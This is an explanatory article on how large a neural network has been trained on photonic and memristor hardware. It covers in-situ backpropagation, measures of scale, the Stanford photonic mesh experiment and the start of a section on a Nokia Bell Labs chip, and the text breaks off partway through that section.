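# How Large a Neural Network Has Been Trained on Photonic and Analog Hardware

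## What counts as training on physical hardware, and how to measure its scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function gives useful answers. Engineers do nearly all of this work on digital processors, mostly graphics chips, which store the weights in memory and fetch them for each calculation. A small research field uses physical processes for part of the work. Light that splits and recombines on a silicon chip, or current that flows through a grid of programmable resistors, can carry out the multiplications that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Digital machines use a good deal of their time and energy moving weights between memory and processor, and hardware that multiplies where it stores the weights avoids much of that traffic.

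Most photonic and analog hardware only runs networks that a computer has already trained. *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* (Aguirre, Sebastian and colleagues, 2024) lists prototypes built from memristors (programmable resistors), and most of these prototypes do no training. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) described the wider field as a niche of small laboratory demonstrations, in which no training method had yet matched the scale and performance of the standard algorithm on digital machines. A single reported number rarely establishes how large these demonstrations are, because papers use "training on hardware" for very different divisions of work between the device and the computer beside it, and they count parameters in different ways.

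### Three jobs in training one layer

Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, performs three operations for each layer of a network. Each layer has a weight matrix W and receives an input vector x. The forward pass computes Wx and sends the result to the next layer, usually through a nonlinear activation function. The backward pass takes the error, which is the difference between the network's final output and the correct answer, and carries it back through the layers. Given the error δ at a layer's outputs, it computes Wᵀδ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, to find how much each input contributed. The update then adds ηδxᵀ to W, so each weight changes by a small constant η (the learning rate) times the error at its output end times the signal at its input end.

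A single output with two inputs can illustrate the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.2 and the inputs are 1 and 2, the forward pass gives 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. If the target is 1, the error is 0.9. The backward pass multiplies the error by each weight, giving 0.45 and −0.18. The signs show that a larger first input and a smaller second one would have brought the output closer to the target, and an earlier layer can use the two values to calculate its own error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 to the first weight and 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18 to the second. The weights are now 0.59 and −0.02, so the same inputs give 0.55, and the error has halved to 0.45.

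Real layers differ mainly in size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each of the three jobs involves all of them for every training example.

### How light and resistors multiply

The basic part of a photonic mesh is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer. It mixes light from two channels on the chip, delays one beam slightly relative to the other, and mixes them again. The delay, or phase shift, determines how much light leaves by each exit. The interferometer multiplies a pair of light amplitudes by a two-by-two matrix, and a grid of interferometers multiplies a longer list of amplitudes by a larger matrix. Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues (2026) give the general method in *Metadevices that compute*. Beam splitters and phase shifters can produce any unitary matrix, meaning one that redistributes light without losing any. Every other matrix factors into two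 unitary matrices with a row of scalings between them, and attenuators supply scalings between zero and one. Training a mesh therefore means training its phases, and changing one phase generally alters many entries of the matrix at once.

In a memristor crossbar, the correspondence is more direct. Horizontal wires carry the inputs as voltages, vertical wires collect currents, and a memristor joins the two at each crossing. The current through each memristor equals voltage times conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents on each vertical wire add up (Kirchhoff's law) to a weighted sum of the inputs. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use two memristors per weight and subtract one current from the other. If 100 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, the first pair could hold 80 and 30 microsiemens for the example's weight of 0.5, and the second could hold 30 and 50 for −0.2.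 Inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, representing 1 and 2, then produce net currents of 5 and −4 microamperes. Their sum is 1 microampere, which represents 0.1 because 10 microamperes represents 1.

Both devices are candidates for training because they also work in reverse. Driving a crossbar's columns and measuring its rows multiplies the input by the transpose of the matrix, using the same conductances (*Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy*, 2017). Light sent into the exits of a mesh also emerges at the entrances multiplied by the transpose, provided the chip is reciprocal, meaning that light travels from A to B just as it travels from B to A. Momeni and colleagues gave uniform loss across the network as a further condition for the usual photonic method. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz and colleagues, 2026) shows that reciprocity is sufficient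 in principle for linear systems, even if the hardware absorbs or amplifies the signal. The conditions are stricter for nonlinear hardware, where ordinary damping generally rules out exact gradients for a signal that evolves over time.

The weight update is the hardest step to perform in the hardware itself. *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) proposed a way to do it in a crossbar. Circuits at the edge of the array convert x and δ into random streams of pulses, one set on the rows and the other on the columns. A single pulse applies half the switching voltage to a device and barely changes it. When a row pulse and a column pulse coincide, the device receives the full voltage and its conductance changes by one small step. Pulses coincide at a rate proportional to x times δ, so each device's conductance changes on average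 by the amount the update requires, and all the devices in the array can update at the same time. A mesh ordinarily can't update this way, because control electronics outside the optical path set its phases.

According to Momeni and colleagues, most photonic and electrical versions of backpropagation compute the activation function and its derivative on a digital processor. This requires converting signals between analog and digital form, which takes a lot of energy. Aguirre and colleagues cite estimates that analog-to-digital converters use as much as 80 to 88% of the energy of a crossbar computing unit.

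### Why train on the device at all

An alternative is ex-situ training, in which a computer trains a model of the device and someone then copies the trained settings to the hardware. It is fast, takes few resources and is easy to repeat. Momeni and colleagues note that an approximate model with some random noise added is often good enough for well-behaved hardware.

Nominally identical devices differ, which is a problem for ex-situ training. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) measured how 1,268 memristors responded to repeated pulses meant to lower their conductance. Most followed a nearly straight line down, but some showed almost no trend and a few drifted upward. Optical hardware has other defects, such as misalignment, fabrication errors and detector noise. In *Beyond Silicon*, Fischer, Ay and colleagues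 (2026) call the mismatch between model and device the "reality gap". This gap can be large. The optical device in *Arbitrary control over multimode wave propagation for machine learning* (2024), which has 10,000 parameters, read only 60% of handwritten digits correctly after ex-situ training, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a small network on an ordinary computer.

Training on the device narrows the gap because the error signal reflects the defects of the hardware that will run the network. Bösch and colleagues show this precisely for devices whose parameters enter the governing equations linearly. For these devices, an experimenter can compute the gradient from measured signals alone, without knowing the current value of any parameter, so slow drift and unknown calibration offsets do not bias it. The experimenter still needs to know the structure of the circuit. The resulting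 settings also suit only one particular chip, and a second chip with different defects may need its own training.

### A ladder of claims

Claims about training and physical hardware fall on a ladder, according to how much of the work the device does.

| Claim | Forward pass | Backward pass | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a device | Computer | Computer | Computer; no device holds the result |
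| Ex-situ training | Computer | Computer | Computer, which copies the final settings to the device |
| Physical forward pass only | Device | Computer | Computer calculates each change and writes it to the device |
| Physical forward and backward pass | Device | Device | Computer calculates each change from measured signals and writes it |
| Updates made inside the devices as well | Device | Device | Device forms the product of signal and error and changes its own setting |

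A paper can describe fabricated memristors and still belong on the bottom rung. Aguirre and colleagues complain that most studies claiming memristor networks measured one or a few devices and then simulated the network's accuracy in software. Gokmen and Vlasov's well-known estimate of a 30,000-fold speed-up also belongs on the bottom rung, because it concerns a chip they had specified but not built.

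The main method in the middle category is physics-aware training, in which the real device runs the forward pass and a digital model of it supplies the gradients. The model can be fairly crude, since its gradients only have to point in roughly the right direction.

In the broad sense, in-situ training means adjusting parameters using signals measured on the device that runs the network. This covers the top three rungs. Bösch and colleagues use the term only for methods in which the hardware also helps generate the learning signal, which excludes physics-aware training. Readers therefore can't tell from "in-situ" in a title what performed the backward pass.

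The top two rungs differ in whether the hardware also does the weight update. Bösch and colleagues assume that an external teacher applies the updates, but the difference matters for speed, as *Training large-scale ANNs on simulated resistive crossbar arrays* (2019) explains. In a layer with n inputs and n outputs, a crossbar can compute the forward and backward products in a time that does not grow with n, while a computer needs on the order of n² operations to work out the update. The update is a third of the arithmetic, so if it stays digital, moving the other two-thirds to the crossbar cuts the digital operations by a factor of three at most, however fast and efficient the crossbar is.

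Some experiments do not fit neatly on any rung. In their larger networks, Renaudineau and colleagues read and reprogrammed physical memristors throughout training, but software emulated the forward pass, doing the multiplications with conductances measured on the array. Their main learning rules have no backward pass. Other experiments use optics to supply the learning signal for a network whose weights are entirely digital. For cases like these, it is useful to record whether hardware or software performed the forward pass, the backward pass, and the weight update.

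### Four measures of scale

Trained physical parameters are the device settings that training changes, such as phase shifts or conductances. Total network parameters include every weight, whether on or off the physical hardware. The two counts can differ greatly, and papers tend to highlight the larger one.

The simplest source of confusion is counting memristors as weights when each weight uses a pair of them. The largest array that Renaudineau and colleagues used has 8,064 memristors, so it holds at most 4,032 weights. A single layer that sorts 8 × 8 pixel images into ten classes has 640 weights and needs 1,280 memristors. For 28 × 28 pixel images, it has 7,840 weights and needs 15,680 memristors.

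Reusing a chip can make a network's parameter count larger than the number of adjustable elements on the chip. Suppose a chip has 16 adjustable phases and an experimenter runs a three-layer network on it, loading new settings for each layer in turn. Training finds 48 values, but the chip holds only 16 at a time, and the rest wait in digital memory. Both numbers are correct measures of scale, 48 for the network and 16 for the hardware built and controlled.

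A system's digital weights can far outnumber its trained physical ones. In reservoir computing, a physical system with fixed internal dynamics transforms the input, and training changes only a final readout layer, which most experimenters keep in software. The system then has no trained physical parameters, however elaborate its physics. A large digital network that learns with the help of an optical device also has none. A common but less extreme arrangement uses a pretrained digital network for the early processing. Renaudineau and colleagues classified full-resolution photographs of bears, but a conventional image network in software first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristors processed only those numbers.

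The third measure is task difficulty, which accuracy alone does not capture. A score of 90% is further above chance with ten classes, where guessing gets 10%, than with two, where it gets 50%. The digital baseline, which is the score the same network gets when a computer trains it on the same data, matters just as much. A device that scores within a point of its baseline has lost little to its imperfect hardware, but the task may still have been easy.

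The fourth measure, training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The three jobs give a quick way to estimate it. Each needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which by the usual convention count as two floating-point operations (FLOP). Three jobs at two operations each make six. A network with N weights that sees D training examples therefore takes about

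6 × N × D FLOP.

The two-weight example comes to 12. D includes repeats, so a dataset that the network goes through 30 times counts 30 times. For language models, D is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text.

The rule assumes a dense network, which applies each weight once per example, and ignores activation functions and other small costs. It overestimates the compute needed to train the network that Gokmen and Vlasov simulated. That network has layers of 784, 256, 128 and 10 units, for a total of 234,752 weights, and was trained on 60,000 images 30 times. The rule gives 2.5 trillion FLOP, but training doesn't require carrying the error back through the first layer to the pixels, and leaving out that product lowers the total to 1.8 trillion. This correction is negligible in deep networks. For convolutional networks, which apply each weight at many positions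 in an image, the rule can underestimate the total by a factor of hundreds.

For analog hardware, 6 × N × D is only the amount of arithmetic that a digital computer would need to do the same training. Light passing through a mesh performs no floating-point operations. Hadia and colleagues describe such networks as analog approximators, subject to noise, drift and limited precision, and they decline to calculate speed or efficiency ratios between papers because the papers use different methods to count operations. The count is also ambiguous because light amplitudes are complex numbers, and one multiplication and addition of complex numbers takes eight ordinary operations, compared with two for real numbers.

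The choice of training method makes a raw count of physical operations even more misleading. The crudest way to find a gradient is to nudge each parameter in turn and measure the change in output, which takes a separate run for every parameter. Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of parameters. Counting every pass a chip performed would therefore make the least efficient method look like the largest training run. The equivalence avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure the time or energy the hardware used.

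### The test tasks

XOR is the smallest test in common use. The network receives two binary inputs and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Fischer and colleagues point out that a purely linear network cannot get all four cases right, so XOR tests whether a device can train through a nonlinearity. It shows very little about scale. Renaudineau and colleagues cite an earlier memristor experiment that ran the backward pass in hardware, which puts it high on the ladder, but it solved XOR with six devices.

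Sorting points in a plane is a harder task. Each example is a pair of coordinates, and the network has to learn a boundary, for instance between a central disc and the ring around it. With two classes, guessing gets half of the points right. Vowel recognition uses real data. Experimenters reduce recordings of speakers to a handful of acoustic measurements, so the task suits small chips with only a few input channels. The chance level depends on the number of vowels, and is 25% for four.

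MNIST is the first task here that most machine-learning researchers would recognise as a benchmark, though an easy one. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, in ten classes. Small crossbars cannot take all 784 pixels as inputs, so experimenters often shrink the images to 8 × 8. Aguirre and colleagues warn that this changes the dataset and that the results should not be compared with scores on the original.

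CIFAR-10 also has ten classes and a 10% chance level, but its 60,000 images are colour photographs of objects, and small fully connected networks do poorly on them. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. Aguirre and colleagues recommend judging a device or chip with standard deep networks on CIFAR and ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They treat MNIST as a starting point.

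Language modelling is much harder than any of these. The network reads a passage of text and predicts the next token from a vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands, so a random guess is almost never right. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as uncertain as it is under the model's predictions. Lower is better, but no model reaches the perfect score of 1 because real text is never fully predictable. Most frontier training runs, the largest digital runs of their time, also begin with language modelling.

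## The Stanford photonic mesh: measuring gradients by sending light backward

In 2018 a group at Stanford University worked out how to run backpropagation through a photonic mesh using light. They built on an earlier photonic network, which its designers had trained off the chip. Those designers had also suggested training on the chip by adjusting one phase shifter at a time. *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation* (Hughes, Minkov and colleagues, 2018) proposed a procedure that needs three passes of light per layer, however many phase shifters the layer has. Some of the same people later helped build a chip that could do this. *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (Pai, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to train a three-layer network.

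The 2018 work was done entirely in simulation. Hughes and colleagues simulated the light in a small mesh with three inputs, then trained two networks in software. One learned XOR with two 3 × 3 meshes in about 400 iterations. The other used six 4 × 4 meshes to separate an oblong ring of points from its surroundings, and classified 91% of the points correctly. Both results therefore belong on the bottom rung of the ladder. It is easy to miss this because a review, *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), lists the XOR result in its overview table of in-situ training.

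### Where the gradient comes from

A complex number describes the light at any point in a waveguide. Its squared magnitude is the optical power, and its angle is the phase. Let x be this number at one phase shifter during the forward pass. Increasing the phase shift by a small amount dφ rotates x, which amounts to adding i·x·dφ to it. The added light travels through the mesh and changes the outputs, and therefore the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces.

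How much the loss changes depends on how sensitive it is to extra light at that phase shifter, and the backward pass supplies this sensitivity. The experimenter encodes the derivative of the loss at each output as light and sends it into the exits of the mesh. The light pattern this creates inside the chip is the adjoint field. Because the chip is reciprocal, the adjoint field at the phase shifter, x_adj, is exactly the sensitivity required: a small change dx in the forward light changes the loss by the real part of x_adj·dx. Putting i·x·dφ in place of dx gives

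∂L/∂φ = Re(i·x·x_adj) = −Im(x·x_adj),

where Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts.

A camera or photodetector measures only power, so it can't measure this product directly. Hughes and colleagues got round the problem with interference. The adjoint light eventually leaves through the entrances of the mesh, where the experimenter measures its amplitude and phase. A computer then takes the complex conjugate (reversing the sign of the imaginary part), multiplies it by −i and adds it to the original input, and the experimenter sends this sum forward through the mesh. Conjugating a light wave is equivalent to running it backward in time. The conjugated light therefore retraces the adjoint light's path and produces x_adj*, the conjugate of x_adj, at every phase shifter. The power there is

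p_sum = |x − i·x_adj*|² = |x|² + |x_adj|² − 2·Im(x·x_adj).

The first two terms are the powers that the camera already recorded in the forward and backward passes. Subtracting them and halving the remainder leaves the gradient:

−Im(x·x_adj) = (p_sum − p_forward − p_adjoint) / 2.

We can check this with x = 2 + i and x_adj = 1 − i. Their product is 3 − i, so the gradient should be 1. The forward power is 2² + 1² = 5 and the adjoint power is 1² + 1² = 2. The conjugate of x_adj is 1 + i, and multiplying it by −i gives 1 − i. Adding that to x gives 3, which has a power of 9. The formula then gives (9 − 5 − 2) / 2 = 1, the expected gradient.

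Changing the phase directly gives the same answer. Increasing the phase by 0.01 radians changes x by 0.01 × i × (2 + i) = −0.01 + 0.02i. Multiplying this change by x_adj gives 0.01 + 0.03i, whose real part is 0.01, so the loss rises by 0.01. The gradient is positive, so training should reduce this phase.

The experiment's preprint, *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (2022), includes the minus sign in the formula. The version in *Science* omits it, so in this example one side of the equation equals −1 and the other equals 1. The error is only in the printed equation; the expression in terms of powers is correct in both versions.

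The derivation also explains why accounts of the method give different conditions for it. The formula −Im(x·x_adj) needs only reciprocity. Calculating the gradient from measured powers also requires the conjugated light to reproduce the adjoint field throughout the mesh, which it does exactly only if the mesh loses no light. Uniform loss is harmless because it rescales every gradient by a known factor, but loss that differs between paths distorts the reproduced field. In the three-input mesh that Hughes and colleagues simulated, sharp bends scattered away 41% of the light, and transmission varied by roughly 5 to 10% with the choice of input, yet the method recovered the gradient with good fidelity.

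### The chip and its 36 phases

A foundry in Singapore made the chip, a triangular mesh of 15 Mach-Zehnder interferometers joining six waveguides. Training adjusts six of the interferometers, which form a programmable 4 × 4 matrix. Circuits on either side of the matrix prepare the incoming light and analyse the outgoing light, and they swap roles when light travels backward. A fifth channel, alongside the matrix's four, carries a reference beam because phase can only be measured relative to another phase.

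Pai and colleagues gave their mesh three features that photonic meshes usually lack. Light could enter and leave at both ends, the circuits at the ends could set and measure phase as well as amplitude, and a small tap beside every phase shifter sent 3% of the passing light up to an infrared camera above the chip.

Neither version of the paper states the number of trained phases, but it follows from the design. A mesh that can produce any unitary matrix on N channels needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers, each with two adjustable phases, one inside it and one at its input. A four-channel mesh therefore has 6 interferometers and 12 phases. Pai and colleagues give the same formula in an appendix to the preprint, along with N further phases at the outputs, which they leave to the computer and omit from the protocol. Those phases would have made no difference here, because the network discards the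 phase of each layer's output. The three layers have 36 trained parameters in total, and the digital part of the network has none.

The chip held only 12 of the 36 at a time, because Pai and colleagues reloaded the same 4 × 4 matrix with new settings for each layer. They say a practical machine would give every layer its own mesh.

### One training step

The task was to sort noisy points in a plane into two classes, with 200 points for training and 50 for testing. Each point's two coordinates set the light amplitudes in two of the four channels. The other two channels received equal amplitudes that kept the total power the same for every point.

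In the forward pass, this light crosses the matrix, and the computer reads the power at each output and takes its square root. This gives the amplitude without its phase, which is the absolute value the network uses as its activation function. The computer programs the result as the input to the second layer, loads the second layer's 12 phases, and repeats the process for the third. After the third layer, it adds the power in outputs 1 and 2, does the same for outputs 3 and 4, and converts the two totals into probabilities for the two classes.

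The backward pass starts from the third layer. The computer differentiates the loss, and the experimenters send the result as light into the exits of the mesh, then measure the amplitude and phase of the light that emerges at the entrances. The computer combines this measurement with the derivative of the absolute value to get the error signal for the second layer, and the process repeats back to the first. The derivative depends on the phase of each layer's output, which the forward pass discards, so the experimenters have to measure that phase too. They do this by interfering pairs of channels at four settings a quarter-turn apart and calculating the phase from the four powers, which turns out to be the weakest part of the experiment.

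Finally, the computer adds the input and conjugated adjoint light for each layer and sends the sum through the mesh. The camera records the power at every phase shifter a third time, and the computer subtracts the two earlier readings to get the gradients. It passes these to Adam, a standard optimiser that bases each change on a running record of past gradients, and then sets new voltages on the heaters that control the phases.

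Each iteration used one training point and took nine optical passes, three per layer, not counting repeats to measure phase. Changing the phases one at a time would have taken 36 extra runs of the network. The difference is modest with 36 parameters but grows with the number of phase shifters.

On the ladder of claims, this is a physical forward and backward pass with a digital update. The optics did the matrix multiplications in both directions and formed the product of the forward and adjoint fields. The computer handled the activation functions and their derivatives, the loss, the addition for the third pass, the subtraction and the optimiser. Charles Roques-Carmes of MIT, who was not an author, stressed in a news report republished by Yole Group that this makes the system a hybrid. The error signal never passed between layers as light. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end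 on-chip backpropagation training* (2025) cites the lack of a scalable on-chip gradient for the activation function as one reason that computers still train most photonic networks.

Laser Focus World's *Photonic neural network chip makes calculations a breeze* (2023) gives the chip's calculation time as less than a billionth of a second, but training runs took up to 31 hours. The camera could image only part of the chip at once, so a motorised stage moved it five times in each of the three steps and waited for it to settle. That comes to 15 moves per iteration, or 15,000 for a run of 1,000 iterations. If the longest run had 1,000 iterations, each took a little under two minutes. A laptop could do the equivalent arithmetic for the whole run in well under a second. The delay is not a good measure of how fast photonic hardware can be, since detectors built into the chip would remove the need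 for the camera, but it explains why the experiment was so small.

### What the accuracies measure

Pai and colleagues used three boundary shapes: a ring, a circle, and a pair of interlocking crescents called moons. The results are easier to interpret if we compare where training and evaluation took place.

| Task | Training | Evaluation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
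| Ring | Computer | Chip | Not given | 90% |
| Moons | Computer | Chip | Not given | 98% |
| Circle | Chip | Computer | 93% | 96% |
| Moons, measured phases | Chip | Computer | 87% | 94% |
| Moons, phases from the digital model | Chip, with computed phases | Computer | 95% | 98% |

No network in the table was both trained and evaluated on the chip. For the networks trained on the chip, the researchers put the learned phases into an ideal digital model of the mesh and measured that model's accuracy, which they call "model" accuracy. They say in *Science* that they evaluated off the chip for convenience, because the networks in the first two rows had shown close agreement between the chip and the model.

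That shortcut is a reasonable way to show that the measured gradients were useful for training, but it can't show whether training on the chip compensated for the chip's defects. Settings that compensate for a defect could even score worse on a flawless model than on the chip. To test for this benefit, the experimenters would have had to run the trained network on the chip and compare it with one trained on a computer and then copied to the chip.

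The two on-chip moons results differ in where the phases came from. The first used phases measured on the chip, which made the gradients inaccurate enough to hold training back. The second kept the measured amplitudes but took the correct phases, which the paper calls ground truth, from the digital model. This cut the average gradient error by roughly a factor of ten and raised training accuracy from 87% to 95%, with 16 more of the 200 training points classified correctly. Test accuracy rose from 94% to 98%, but this is weaker evidence because it reflects a difference of only two of the 50 test points.

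Training on the moons dataset using only measured signals therefore reached 94%, while the 98% run used information that only a simulation of the chip could supply. Summaries tend to omit this distinction. For example, the report that Yole Group republished gives "up to 98 percent" as the accuracy of training on the chip. The correction is still useful because it indicates that most of the gradient error came from the phase measurements. More accurate phase measurements would probably have closed most of the gap.

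A few of these numbers differ between versions of the paper. In the preprint's text, the corrected moons run stops early at 1,000 iterations and reaches 97% on the test set, but the caption for the same experiment gives 98%. The published paper also gives 98%, and the manuscript revised for the journal shows that network at iteration 1,800. In that manuscript's text, Pai and colleagues report 96% in training and 93% on the test set for the circle network, the reverse of the published figures. The published order is almost certainly right, since 93% of the 50 test points is not a whole number.

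The labels are noisy, so even a perfect boundary would misclassify some points. The circle run closely followed its digital counterpart, with similar swings in the loss between iterations. This agreement is better evidence for the method than any of the accuracies, because it shows that the chip's gradients were close enough to the calculated ones for it to train much as a computer does.

### Taking the subtraction off the computer

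Digital subtraction requires more conversions and memory as the mesh grows. Every phase shifter needs three power readings per step, each converted to digital form, and the first two must be stored until the third arrives. Hughes and colleagues had already suggested avoiding the storage by modulating one of the two interfering fields and picking out the part of the power that varies with it.

Pai and colleagues tried a version of this. Instead of a single sum, they alternated between x − i·x_adj* and x + i·x_adj*, switching the adjoint part's phase between 0 and π. The powers that do not depend on interference are the same at both settings and cancel, leaving

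−Im(x·x_adj) = (p₊ − p₋) / 4,

where p₊ and p₋ are the powers at the two settings. In the earlier example, p₊ is 9. The other field is (2 + i) + i(1 + i) = 1 + 2i, so p₋ is 5, and (9 − 5) / 4 is again 1. The preprint describes an earlier form of the scheme that sweeps the phase continuously from 0 to 2π. The switch between two values is simpler to build, since a photodiode and a differential amplifier could do the subtraction and a small circuit could hold the new voltage.

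The group tested the scheme in parts, and the parts worked, but they did not use it to train the neural network or any mesh from end to end. On the mesh, they measured gradients for the simpler problem of adjusting the chip's matrix towards a fixed target, the four-point Fourier transform. The chip had no circuit for adding the two fields, so a computer calculated both inputs, and it also did the subtraction afterwards. The group tested the electronic feedback loop separately, on a single phase shifter.

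In the test on the mesh, the alternating scheme produced more accurate gradients than digital subtraction, probably because digital subtraction compares light travelling forward with light travelling backward, and the taps pick up a different fraction in each direction. The alternating scheme compares only forward-travelling light.

### The 64-port network is a simulation

The same paper reports 97.2% accuracy on MNIST, but this result comes from a software simulation of a two-layer network with 64 channels per layer, not from the physical experiment. By the formula used above, each mesh would need 2,016 interferometers and 4,032 phases, so the simulated network has 8,064 trained phases, 224 times as many as the real one. A computer first takes the Fourier transform of each 28 × 28 image and keeps 64 complex numbers from it as the network's input.

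Pai and colleagues trained this model for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 600 images. Without hardware errors, the best accuracy was 97.2%. They then repeated the training with 72 combinations of detector noise, optical loss and errors in setting and measuring the light, and accuracy fell to about 95% on average. Noise at the taps reduced accuracy the most, followed by errors in the measured phase. At the highest tap-noise setting, the error rate rose by 2.7 percentage points from an average of 3.7%.

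The simulation gives some reason to think that moderate errors would not stop a larger mesh from training. It can only include the errors its designers thought to model, however, and the four-port experiment had already lost accuracy to phase errors that its calibration was supposed to prevent. (The preprint's version of the simulation is smaller, with 30 passes through the data.)

### The case for scaling up

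The argument for splitting the work between the optics and a computer is that matrix multiplication grows faster than the activation functions as the mesh gets larger. Multiplying by an N × N matrix takes a digital processor about N² multiplications, while the optical version takes N inputs and N measurements. Activation functions take only about N operations, so leaving them to the computer adds little computation. At 64 channels, the optics would do 4,096 multiplications in each direction for every 64 activations.

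A digital step between layers also gives each layer fresh light, whereas in an all-optical network the same light passes through every layer and the losses multiply. A hybrid network can also include layer types that optics handles badly, which Pai and colleagues see as a way to train modern architectures such as transformers. They estimate that a 64-port system could train with a third of the energy of a digital one, assuming electronics built into the same chip, low tap noise, and a digital system that uses 100 femtojoules per floating-point operation.

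Gradient readout scales with N² rather than N, because the matrix has about N² phases and each needs its own monitor. In the preprint's energy analysis, one full gradient measurement requires 3N input settings, 2N output measurements and N² gradient readings. For N = 64, that is 192 inputs, 128 outputs and 4,096 readings, or 12,288 readings if the subtraction is digital. Analog subtraction therefore matters a great deal to the scaling argument, because it makes the most numerous operation use little energy. The efficiency argument also depends on large batches, which spread the energy used in an update over many examples. The training experiment used batches of one, partly because averaged gradients had shown larger relative errors in the preprint. The later analog tests gave better results with batches, but only on the matrix problem and the single phase shifter.

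Others working on similar hardware also point to the need for monitors. The *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) notes that the method requires continuously monitoring light throughout the network at every training step. *Wave-based Neuromorphic Circuit Networks* (2026), which derives a related gradient for electrical circuits, lists the extra forward pass and the local power measurements as disadvantages of the photonic version. Fischer and colleagues consider the approach promising but say it still needs stable optical control and precise measurement to be practical at scale.

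The monitors also remove light from the mesh. A single 3% tap hardly matters, but a path with one tap in each of 64 successive interferometers would keep only 14% of its power. More laser power would compensate, but it would reduce the energy savings that motivate the work. Pai has said that good performance already required relatively high optical power, and the *Science* paper describes the trade-off between input power and detector noise as a hard limit on how many columns of interferometers a mesh can have. Integrated photodetectors should waste less light than taps and a camera.

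Gradient error near the end of training may be harder to remove. Pai and colleagues measured error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the measured and calculated gradients, so zero means the same direction and 0.1 means about 26 degrees apart. On the Fourier-transform problem, this error grew as the matrix approached its target. The gradient is a small difference between larger powers, and it shrinks towards zero while faults in the readings do not. In the example with powers of 9, 5 and 2, a 1% error in the largest reading changes the gradient from 1 to 1.045. If the true gradient were 0.01 and the powers were of similar size, the same fault would be several times larger than the gradient. Pai and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients mean more iterations, which can cancel out the time saved on each one.

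The phase shifters are also a problem at larger sizes. They are tiny heaters that change the speed of light in the silicon, and according to Laser Focus World they are slow, use a lot of energy, and warm their neighbours. This stray heat unintentionally shifts the neighbours' phases, which the researchers suspect contributed to their gradient errors. The alternatives are mechanical actuators, which use no power to hold a setting, and materials whose optical properties respond directly to voltage. Pai told the magazine that scaling up the training would need more efficient control of this kind, and described the work as a proof of concept on a relatively small network.

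## The Nokia Bell Labs chip: a full backward pass in silicon photonics

The Stanford mesh multiplied matrices with light, but a computer calculated every activation function. In 2023 Pai told Laser Focus World that the next step was to put the nonlinear operations on the chip as well. Farshid Ashtiani, Mohamad Hossein Idjadi and Kwangwoong Kim did much of this at Nokia Bell Labs. Their June 2025 preprint, *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, describes a chip that trains a network with 24 weights and computes both a layer's activation function and the derivative that backpropagation needs. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

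### The missing derivative

Carrying the error back through the transposed weights is only part of the backward pass. Each hidden unit's inputs act through its activation function, so backpropagation also multiplies by the slope of that function, taken at the value the unit had in the forward pass:

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ σ′(z₁).

Here δ₂ is the error at the output, z₁ contains the hidden units' weighted input sums, σ′ is the slope of the activation function, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a unit is on a flat part of the function, its slope is zero. Small changes to its input weights would not affect the output, so they stay unchanged.

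Light sent backward through a reciprocal circuit gives W₂ᵀδ₂ but not σ′(z₁). In *Training neural networks with end-to-end optical backpropagation*, Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2025) explain that to supply σ′(z₁), an optical component must respond nonlinearly to light going forward and linearly to light coming back, and must scale the returning light in proportion to the slope of its forward response. Most optical materials respond in much the same way to light from either direction.

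Ashtiani and colleagues avoided this problem by using dedicated hardware for the derivative on the same chip. They also chose an activation function with a simple derivative, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs unchanged, so its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones.

One type of device can produce both functions. A PIN attenuator is a short piece of waveguide whose absorption depends on the electric current through it. A steady beam of light enters the attenuator, an amplifier converts the weighted sum z into a drive signal, and the transmitted light represents the output. Suppose the fraction of light transmitted equals the drive signal between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 below that range and at 1 above it. With an amplifier gain of 1, sums of 0.3 and 0.8 let through 0.3 and 0.8 of the light, matching a ReLU. With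 a gain of 50, both sums let through all the light, while a negative sum still lets through none. This matches the ReLU's step-shaped derivative, except that the transmission rises gradually for sums between 0 and 0.02 instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The measured curves have these two shapes at low and high gain.

The group also measured photonic versions of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and versions of both the sigmoid and the ReLU that use a ring-shaped modulator. The trained network uses only the ReLU.

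### One training example on the chip

The network has two inputs, eight hidden units and one output, which makes 2 × 8 + 8 × 1 = 24 weights. The chip holds all of them at once, whereas the Stanford chip held 12 of its 36 phases at a time.

Each weight is a pair of attenuators. Incoming light splits equally between them, and a pair of photodetectors subtracts one output from the other. Transmissions of 0.75 and 0.25 make a weight of 0.5, and swapping them makes −0.5. The photodetectors measure only power, so the chip doesn't need the phase measurements that caused most of the gradient error at Stanford. The chip also ran without active temperature control, because the attenuators work across a wide band of wavelengths.

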